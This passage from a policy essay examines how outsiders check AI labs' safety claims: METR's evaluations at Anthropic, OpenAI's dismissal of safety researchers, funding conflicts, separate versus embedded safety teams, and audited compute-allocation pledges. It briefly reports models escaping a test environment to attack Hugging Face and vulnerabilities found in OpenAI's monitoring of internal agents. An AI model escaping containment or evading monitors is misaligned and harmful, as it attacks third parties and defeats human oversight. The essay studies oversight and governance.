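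But OpenAI's description leaves out checking the labs' claims about their own models, a job outsiders are especially suited to. This requires access that, by OpenAI's account, mostly belongs to the labs, and no grant can buy it. Outsiders can pay to use a released model, but only the company can provide an unreleased one, a version without safeguards, or its records of training and compute.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, shows how much the company's terms matter to an outside evaluator. METR, a nonprofit, had access to the model for 10 business days through Anthropic's developer interface and ran a small number of its own tests (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one staff interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved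 the final text. An evaluator working this way can spot gaps or contradictions in what the company provides, but would have trouble finding something the company had not noticed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was already getting a much closer look at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

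METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not be surprising. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe.

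Anthropic's reason is somewhat persuasive. If the evidence showed which methods had sped up its research, publishing it could help every competitor go faster when Anthropic was asking the industry to slow down. The same redactions would also protect its commercial lead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both kinds of reason for not sharing everything, since some information could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Readers who cannot see the removed passages cannot tell how many served each purpose.

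Through this access, outsiders still learned things they could not have learned otherwise. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. But in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

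METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capability research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check could have tested Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety's share of research and development compute. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision, which may have been as ordinary as a lack of time. Despite METR's access, outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the figure, because the company could narrow the assessment while it was under way.

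METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. So far, criticism does not seem to have reduced its access to Anthropic much. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey. For the review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic invited METR back for the longer assessment three months later.

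One company's tolerance of outside evaluators over a few months is a good sign but not a guarantee. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported in October that six METR staff had access like an employee's and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could require redactions. Both descriptions are accurate, and the November assessment reflected both conditions. METR published a conclusion that Anthropic could not block, but without much of the evidence a sceptical reader would need to check it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, added that METR had not had unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

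Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had pointed out a problem with this kind of arrangement before the assessment came out. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argued that people were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims before the companies had made claims precise enough to verify. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment. If the evidence is also secret, other researchers cannot correct that judgment, and the field cannot turn it into a standard.

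Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and was willing to accept the redactions in exchange. He also wanted Congress to subpoena the full report. A subpoena would compel disclosure, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it. If a company withdraws that agreement, an evaluator like METR can keep its staff and funding, but it would lose the project about as quickly as a team inside the lab would.

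### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not say what the information was or who had received it.

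The three denied the allegation in an open letter on 8 October to the company's safety bodies. They wrote that OpenAI's communication about their firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of their account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, was part of his work. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

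OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. The public evidence does not settle the dispute. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help a safety investigation, so both sides could be describing the same events. Companies have good reasons to protect such information, including the risk of model theft, and would probably let fewer evaluators in if staff ignored agreed limits.

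The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. OpenAI has not explained publicly what the three did wrong, so their colleagues cannot tell which answers to an evaluator's questions would be safe. Since answering may put their salary, shares and career at risk, the cautious course is to say as little as possible. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen interviews with staff, and interviews like those would be much less useful if employees feared for their jobs.

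OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later told an interviewer that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. His account resembles Balesni's, though both men were defending themselves and OpenAI saw the facts differently.

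OpenAI still gives some outsiders access. Later in October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published the results of a three-week exercise inside the company, which Bot Mutiny also summarised. They had found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. OpenAI's own staff had built the monitoring system and worked with it every day, so the exercise is good evidence that outsiders with access find things that insiders miss.

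### When the companies pay

OpenAI's first large grants for outside alignment research came from its Superalignment team. In December 2023 the team announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team three months later.

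The grants seem to have outlasted the team. Researchers were still acknowledging the programme in their papers well after May 2024. Managers reassessed the team's own compute budget every quarter, but a reorganisation could not affect money already paid to a university. The grantees did lose the group at OpenAI that had chosen their subjects and would have been the most interested in their results. OpenAI does not appear to have run another round under the Superalignment name.

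OpenAI's later contribution to the Alignment Project gave the company less influence. OpenAI says that its money let the British institute fund more projects that had already passed review, without creating a new selection process or affecting the existing one. A grantee therefore has little reason to please OpenAI in particular. The $7.5 million is also a small sum for OpenAI, whose revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, a rate at which it takes in that amount in about three hours. The fund would therefore be unwise to assume that OpenAI will keep such a minor expense through every change of strategy.

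In the theoretical projects that the Alignment Project supports, a company that provides funding could have more influence over which questions researchers ask than over what they find. People usually worry that company money will buy favourable results, but it is hard to see how it could here, since a proof about game theory is either correct or not. A company might, however, gladly pay for work on cryptography for years and never pay for a study of whether it kept its promises.

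Evaluation is more vulnerable because the company being evaluated pays for it. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead a team of evaluators working inside Anthropic. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for paying them. Anthropic is paying Accenture but said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

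A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets that test depends on whether it is applied to the whole firm or to Faculty, where the people writing the reports work. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue of roughly $70 billion. Faculty is far smaller, so the same money could be a large part of its income. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a finding that a leading model was unsafe could hurt that business.

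METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says they have also given it access and tokens. One member of its team at Anthropic had been discussing a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Evaluators have the same skills as the labs' own researchers, so labs will often want to hire them, and this conflict of interest remains even when an evaluator's organization refuses the lab's money.

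Some philanthropic donors also have financial ties to the labs. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt also invested. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. These ties do not mean that the donors favour either company, and Tallinn has repeatedly called for AI development to slow down. But a nonprofit that refuses company money on principle may still have a main donor who has profited from the company it studies.

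These cases suggest that who controls access matters more than who pays. METR has criticised Anthropic in public while accepting free tokens but no fee, and a theorist whose grant came partly from OpenAI can publish whatever the mathematics shows. But neither could have made Anthropic go ahead with the check of its compute. Pooled funding would solve the problem Anthropic described with its payments to Accenture, but the evaluators would still need the company to give them access. Miles Brundage accepted a similar limit in 2024, when he left OpenAI to publish more freely and gave up some inside information.

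## Separate safety teams or safety staff inside product teams

An AI company can give its safety staff a dedicated team, with its own head and budget, or embed them in the teams that build models. OpenAI and Google have both defended reorganisations by saying that safety staff do more good when they work closely with the people building models. They may be right, but a company that wanted to cut safety work quietly could give the same reason.

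### The case for embedding

Developers settle much of what makes a model safe or dangerous early, when they choose its training data, decide which behaviour to reward and connect it to tools. A safety researcher on the training team can ask for different data before the run starts, when it is still easy to change. One who first sees the model a month before launch can ask for filters or a delay, but by then it is usually too late to change the training data. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave this reason when OpenAI merged safety into research in July 2026, saying he wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

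Altman and Brockman had made a longer version of the argument in May 2024, after Jan Leike resigned and accused OpenAI of putting products before safety. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* carries their full statement. They wrote that nobody can imagine every future scenario, so OpenAI needed "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Their example was GPT-4, whose behaviour OpenAI had kept improving after release as it learned how people used and abused it. They also expected models to start acting on users' behalf, which would require care over what a model is connected to while it trains. The people running the training choose those connections, so safety staff who want to influence the choice need to work close to them. In 2026, models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face,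 which supports this part of the argument.

The two men added that OpenAI did not know when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They did not say who would decide whether a model had reached the bar. They promised more safety research on "different timescales" but did not mention compute or the team OpenAI had just dissolved, so they left Leike's main complaint unanswered.

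A tight feedback loop works best if AI improves gradually. OpenAI stated this assumption in a later document, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and in 2019 it held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, an approach OpenAI calls iterative deployment. If progress is gradual, the people studying today's model should work alongside its developers. The Superalignment team instead expected current methods to fail on systems much smarter than people. In that case, lessons from today's products may not carry over, and somebody has to work on a problem that no product has yet.

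Separate teams can also become isolated. Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information in 2024 that walling off the Superalignment team might have been a mistake all along, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Embedded researchers are harder to ignore because they share meetings and deadlines with the people who have to fix the problems they find.

Brockman returned to the argument in August 2026, after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team. He promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. That month he also wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking skills. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* treats the timing as awkward because the team that made such estimates no longer existed. But the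 team did exist when OpenAI made the mistake, so the admission is also evidence against relying on a separate team.

### The case for a dedicated team

Safety staff inside a product team work to the product's release schedule. Suppose a safety researcher joins a group that releases four models a year, and each release needs three weeks of testing. Testing takes 12 weeks a year, leaving 40 for longer-term research. If the group speeds up to one release a month, testing takes 36 weeks and leaves 16. The researcher now does 60% less long-term research, though nobody decided to cut it. A separate safety team can keep some members off launch work entirely, provided its head can refuse to lend them out.

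Chen wrote in a July memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Chen presented this as a reason for integration, but the faster pace may also leave integrated researchers too little time for safety work.

A separate budget matters more to a safety team than a separate name. The Superalignment team had its own leaders but no compute budget, so it was isolated but not protected. Its failure is poor evidence about what a dedicated team with its own compute could do.

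A dedicated team also gives outsiders someone to hold responsible. TNW pointed out that a named team used to be responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so regulators, reporters and the company's own staff knew whom to ask. The head of such a team can also consider combined risks, which was part of the Preparedness post's value.

In a product team, the manager who has promised a model by June may also write the safety researcher's performance review. That manager may sincerely believe that a safety objection can wait until July, and the researcher, who knows the manager decides on promotions, may keep quiet without being told to. A safety chief with no launch date to meet is less likely to discourage objections, but still answers to executives who have launch dates.

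### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led transparency work on the safety team (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026) and written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort, but thought OpenAI could not be as careful as necessary while it "sprints from one launch to the next".

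He mainly criticized iterative deployment, which he described as trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. A company can learn from a chatbot's rude answer, but it cannot rely on trial and error when it might not recover from the failure.

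Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The reply did not address the charge that launches came too fast, although the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week.

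Robinson's essay does not clearly favour either separate safety teams or safety staff inside product teams. His complaint about rushed launches fits the argument for giving safety staff managers who have no release date to meet. However, he spent most of his time at OpenAI before the 2026 merger, when the company had a separate safety organisation and still rushed launches. He blamed the culture, which a new reporting line changes slowly, if at all. He also called himself one of the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Rapid growth explains much of that, but it also means that few people there remember earlier failures first-hand.

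### What NASA learned from Columbia

This question has had higher stakes in spaceflight than in most industries. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had tried three times during the flight to get pictures of the possible damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings and did not press the point.

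The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its main report that August, gave as much attention to NASA's organisation as to the foam. It found that the shuttle's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for funding, which weakened them as independent advisers. NASA had set up a separate safety office at its headquarters after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, but that office mainly made policy and did not run the safety work at the space centres. Managers were also under pressure to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date.

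The board also found that engineers who studied the safety of the whole shuttle system were too isolated from the mainstream engineers and had too little influence on design. NASA's safety staff therefore depended on the programme for money but worked apart from the people building and flying the shuttle, which combined the drawbacks of both arrangements.

The board's remedy was an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set the technical standards and alone could approve exceptions. They would decide which events counted as anomalies and check for themselves that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board drew partly on the US Navy's submarine safety and nuclear reactor programmes, the same kind of model that Robinson recommended 23 years later. It wanted the engineers'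 funding and authority to be separate from the shuttle programme, but it also wanted them in closer contact with the engineering work.

NASA followed the advice in part. It opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to examine problems independently of its programmes, and in 2005 it made its chief engineer the technical authority, with named engineers in charge of particular systems. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that April, soon replaced this with a simpler arrangement that kept the engineers' chain of command separate from the programmes. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off again. It missed the shuttle, and NASA waited almost a year before the next flight.

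Before that flight, in June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both formally opposed the launch because of the remaining foam risk. Griffin overruled them, and the flight went safely. They did not fight his decision further because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged.

The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reorganisation worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three ((111/113)²² ≈ 0.67). NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, which could have made flights safer too. The dissent of 2006 is better evidence that something had changed. Safety staff had stayed silent in meetings in 2003, but three years later the two most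 senior specialists put their objections on record, and the administrator had to take responsibility for overruling them.

### A factory where embedding worked

Carmakers had a similar argument over quality. General Motors traditionally relied on inspectors at the end of the production line, who caught faults after workers had built more parts on top of them. Toyota made every worker responsible for quality and let anyone stop the line. In 1984 the two companies reopened a closed GM factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture that used Toyota's methods and employed many of the same workers.

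*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reports that the Fremont factory had about 45 assembly defects per 100 cars, the same as a Toyota factory in Japan, while a conventional GM factory in Massachusetts had about 135. Toyota had changed much else at Fremont, including how managers treated workers, so the lack of a separate inspection stage does not explain the whole difference. But the result is strong evidence against the idea that people who build something cannot be trusted to check it.

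This was possible because the workers could stop production themselves and a fault usually became visible within minutes. An embedded safety researcher who can only ask a product manager to stop is close to the work, as a Toyota worker is, but lacks the worker's authority. A team that releases a model with a rare, dangerous flaw may not learn of it for months, so it gets little of the feedback that taught the factory's workers what to look for.

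### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NASA and Toyota had clear standards to check against. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit it, so an independent engineer could have pointed out that every foam strike broke a rule. Toyota could check whether a car door fit. Nobody has an equivalent specification for a model that will not deceive its users, and researchers are still working out how to detect deception. Altman and Brockman had a point when they wrote that there is "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI.

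Some safety work in a lab resembles compliance. Robinson is probably right that other industries already know how to contain dangerous equipment, rehearse emergencies and make sure someone responds to an alarm. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff were far slower to stop a model than its monitors were to catch it, a problem a nuclear plant operator would recognise. An independent authority is well suited to this work, and to testing whether a model has reached a threshold the company has already written down.

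Alignment research has different needs from standards enforcement, because no one knows how to supervise a system smarter than people. Researchers need computing power, time to try ideas that fail, and close contact with the newest models. Independence from the launch schedule helps protect their time, but physical and organisational distance from the model builders makes their work harder. A lab could therefore reasonably embed alignment researchers with the model builders, give them a protected budget, and keep the people who approve releases outside the chain of managers responsible for shipping. Companies that announce a choice between separation and integration often leave out this combination.

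### Telling integration from dilution

A company that integrates safety work into its product teams and one that dilutes it may announce the reorganisation in the same words. The differences appear over the following year, and headcount alone can hide them. Suppose a lab moves 25 full-time safety researchers into product teams. A year later, 20 of them remain and spend half their time on safety. The lab can truthfully report that it kept 80% of the researchers, but the amount of safety work has fallen from the equivalent of 25 full-time researchers to 10, a drop of 60%.

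| What to compare | Sign of integration | Sign of dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time, before and a year after | Most of those who moved still work mainly on safety | Many have left or do ordinary product work |
| Compute, before and after | Safety experiments get at least as many chips | The team's chips have gone back to the common pool |
| Publications | Researchers still study problems that no current product has | Only reports on new releases appear |
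| Responsibility | One named person answers for the combined risk | Each manager answers for one part |
| Launch records | Safety staff have changed or delayed some releases, with reasons on file | There are no recorded changes, delays or objections |

The 2024 evidence from OpenAI points towards dilution. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to lead strategic initiatives in the same months that nearly half of its AGI safety staff left, by Daniel Kokotajlo's count. These hires do not prove that OpenAI neglected safety, but together with the departures they show that the business side was the one growing. Outsiders have no figures for staff time or compute both before and after the 2026 changes at OpenAI and Google.

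Recorded delays are the most telling of these signs, because the company gives something up by delaying, but they still need interpretation. In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Its Preparedness Framework already called for a pause at the Critical level. A pause required by a written rule does not depend on any one team's standing, so it can survive a reorganisation. But someone must be willing to give the model the rating that triggers the rule, so an outsider would learn more from a record of who proposed the rating and whether anyone argued against it than from the delay alone.

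A lack of delays is harder to interpret, because models may launch on time whether embedded staff fixed problems during training or stopped objecting. The reports that companies publish with new models can help distinguish these cases if they describe earlier versions that failed a safety test and what the developers changed before trying again.

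## Ways to hold a company to a safety budget

Outsiders can check a company's promise to fund safety work only if the promise specifies six things: the total that the share comes from, the period it covers, what counts as safety work, how the company will measure the share, who will audit the figures, and what happens if the company falls short. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute gave a vague total, a period with no schedule, and a purpose that OpenAI later widened. It didn't include a measuring method, an auditor or a penalty.

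### The 2023 pledge, rewritten

OpenAI could have written a pledge that settled all six. For illustration, the version below assumes the company was running the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips in July 2023.

> On 5 July 2023 OpenAI was running chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s. In every quarter from October 2023 to September 2027, it will give the Superalignment team at least 21.9 million H100-hours, as much as a fifth of those chips can provide in a quarter. Research on aligning systems smarter than people counts towards this figure, but tests and safeguards for current products do not. OpenAI will take the hours from its data centres' job records and publish the rate at which it converts each type of chip to H100s. An auditor appointed by the nonprofit board will check the records and publish the result within 45 days. If the team has received less than this minimum, OpenAI will not start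 a training run larger than GPT-4's until it has made up the difference.

With this wording, OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 machines, which would have been a tiny part of its compute by the fourth year. A more generous promise would be a share of all the computing hours the company used each quarter, so that the safety budget grew with the business. A share is harder to check, because an auditor can verify a fixed amount from the safety team's own jobs but needs records for every chip the company owns or rents to verify a share.

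The quarterly minimum would have stopped OpenAI from saving most of the compute for the last year, and it would have given the team a figure to cite when managers refused its requests. But a quota can waste chips. Ten thousand H100s for 25 researchers is 400 each, and the team might not have had enough experiments ready in the first few months. The pledge could let the head of the team return hours in writing, which would leave a record, though a head who wanted to stay on good terms with the executives might give up hours too readily.

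The penalty would give people outside the safety team a reason to care whether the team got its chips, because their own training run would depend on it. But OpenAI would have imposed the penalty on itself and could have dropped it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. A pledge needs somebody outside the company who can enforce it and who has reliable figures.

### Public accounts of compute

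The AI Futures Project has proposed producing those figures through what it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. AI companies would regularly publish how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs these disclosures, even one that never mentions compute, such as a delay before staff may use a new model. Without them, a company could obey the limit on the chips that inspectors watch and break it on the others.

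A week later, Dean and Larsen proposed steps that begin with the company logging every job its chips run. Each entry would give the type of chip, the hours, the time window and the employee or customer account responsible. Entries for research would also point to the code, the data and any AI agents the job started. Entries for customers' requests would record the model, the amount of text and whether the company will train on the results. The company would also keep transcripts, except where a customer has the right to have no data stored.

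The company would then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use.

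To add up hours on different chips, the company would convert them to a common unit such as the H100-hour, which can greatly change the safety team's share. Suppose a safety team gets 10,000 hours on old chips that are half as fast as an H100, and a product team gets 10,000 hours on new chips that are four times as fast as an H100. The safety team has half of the hours but only 11% of the computing. This adjustment would have mattered to the Superalignment team, whose chips were reportedly mostly old.

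An outside auditor would check the accounts. The published report, perhaps every two weeks, would give the shares, the conversion rates, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category. The company would pick these at random, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability category really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

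Dean and Larsen do not think these basic steps are enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong incentive to cheat. Their main worries include companies using outside compute that the accounts leave out and labelling capability work as something else. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead.

An error of that size matters much more for a minimum on safety research than for a limit on capability research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, research without capability benefits takes only 4% of compute. The error could be larger than the whole safety research budget if the 6% is a share of all compute, but it would be only about a quarter of a percentage point if the 6% is a share of each figure.

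Their second example shows the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research without capability benefits | 4% | 11% |
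| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers. Compute for research without capability benefits nearly triples, but only because Dean and Larsen chose to divide it that way. A limit on capability research alone would let a company give everything to customers and nothing to its safety team. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had also included a minimum for safety. One of its options would require at least 70% of compute for customers and at least 25% for safety research that outsiders can see, leaving no more than 5% for everything else.

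Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Research that serves both purposes

The hardest step is sorting jobs into safety and capability research. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. By that rule, the Superalignment team's paper on weak supervisors might not have counted as safety research, because a company could use the same methods to build better products.

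In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also lean towards the capability label in doubtful cases, because they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research through under another name. They want a definition that slows progress when a company cuts the work it covers, holds up when companies relabel their projects, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. Although labelling everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three criteria, they reject that option because it would leave no room for safety research and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and knowledge.

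This also suits a minimum for safety spending, since a company could not meet the minimum with work it would have done anyway. But when the law also limits capability research, a project on supervising stronger models would have to compete with the next training run for the same allowance, and a manager could cut the project without reducing the reported safety share. A company could avoid this by putting mixed work in its own category with a separate limit, but the auditor would then have a third boundary to check.

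### Who should give up the compute

Accounts would show how a lab divides its compute, but not whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model mainly to compare these two sources. It follows one lab over 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Capability research starts with 50% of compute, safety research with 5% and customers with 45%. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

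In the model, some danger builds up every month that the lab has a risky system, and some comes with each step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces all later danger, so early knowledge helps the most. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 40%.

If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, stronger models arrive on the same dates and customers get less service in the meantime. When customers can lose 11.5% of their service over the period, their share of compute can fall from 45% to about 35%, and safety's can rise to nearly 15%. Holding safety's share steady at that level reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%. To reduce it to 51%, the lab has to devote more than a third of its compute to safety at the start and let that share fall to 5% by halfway to the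 final level of capability. A simpler rule, with about 26% for safety until the lab is 30% of the way there and 5% afterwards, reduces the chance to 52.1%.

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the best rule of this kind reduces it to 14%. The model calculates the probability as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total danger over the period. The extra safety compute roughly halves H in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting chance is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%. Policymakers can't use the model to determine which starting chance is right.

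Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. This gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so each point reduces danger about 25% more than a point taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees up when it finishes. Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less for the same reduction in danger if they can use more than about 64% of all compute at that stage. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. In the model, the case for also cutting capability research gets stronger as customers are prepared to lose more service.

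The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is above 64%, slowing the research sacrifices so little that Gan would always take the extra compute from it. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests taking the extra compute from capability research. But the 73% includes serving free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

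Gan also asked what a regulator would lose by fixing a constant safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. In ten of 13 versions of the technology, safety research did not make models more capable, and a share fixed in advance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points compared with one chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, the regulator could do up to 5.9 points worse with the main 11.5% limit, assuming that customers could use the chips freed at the end. Safety work that also speeds up progress is a smaller loss to customers, so a regulator who had known it would do so could have asked for more of it.

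This supports committing early, but only to a constant share. The best front-loaded rule did 6.7 points better than the best constant share, a far bigger gap than the loss from not knowing how well the research would work. It also counts against promises that leave most of the compute until the end, as OpenAI's pledge could be read to allow.

### How far the model can support policy

Safety research is productive in the model because Gan fitted it to a judgement that a year's pause would help a great deal. If safety research is a tenth as productive, taking compute from customers reduces danger more than taking it from capability research, which reverses the main result. The baseline also assumes that danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where danger continues, the fixed rule leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

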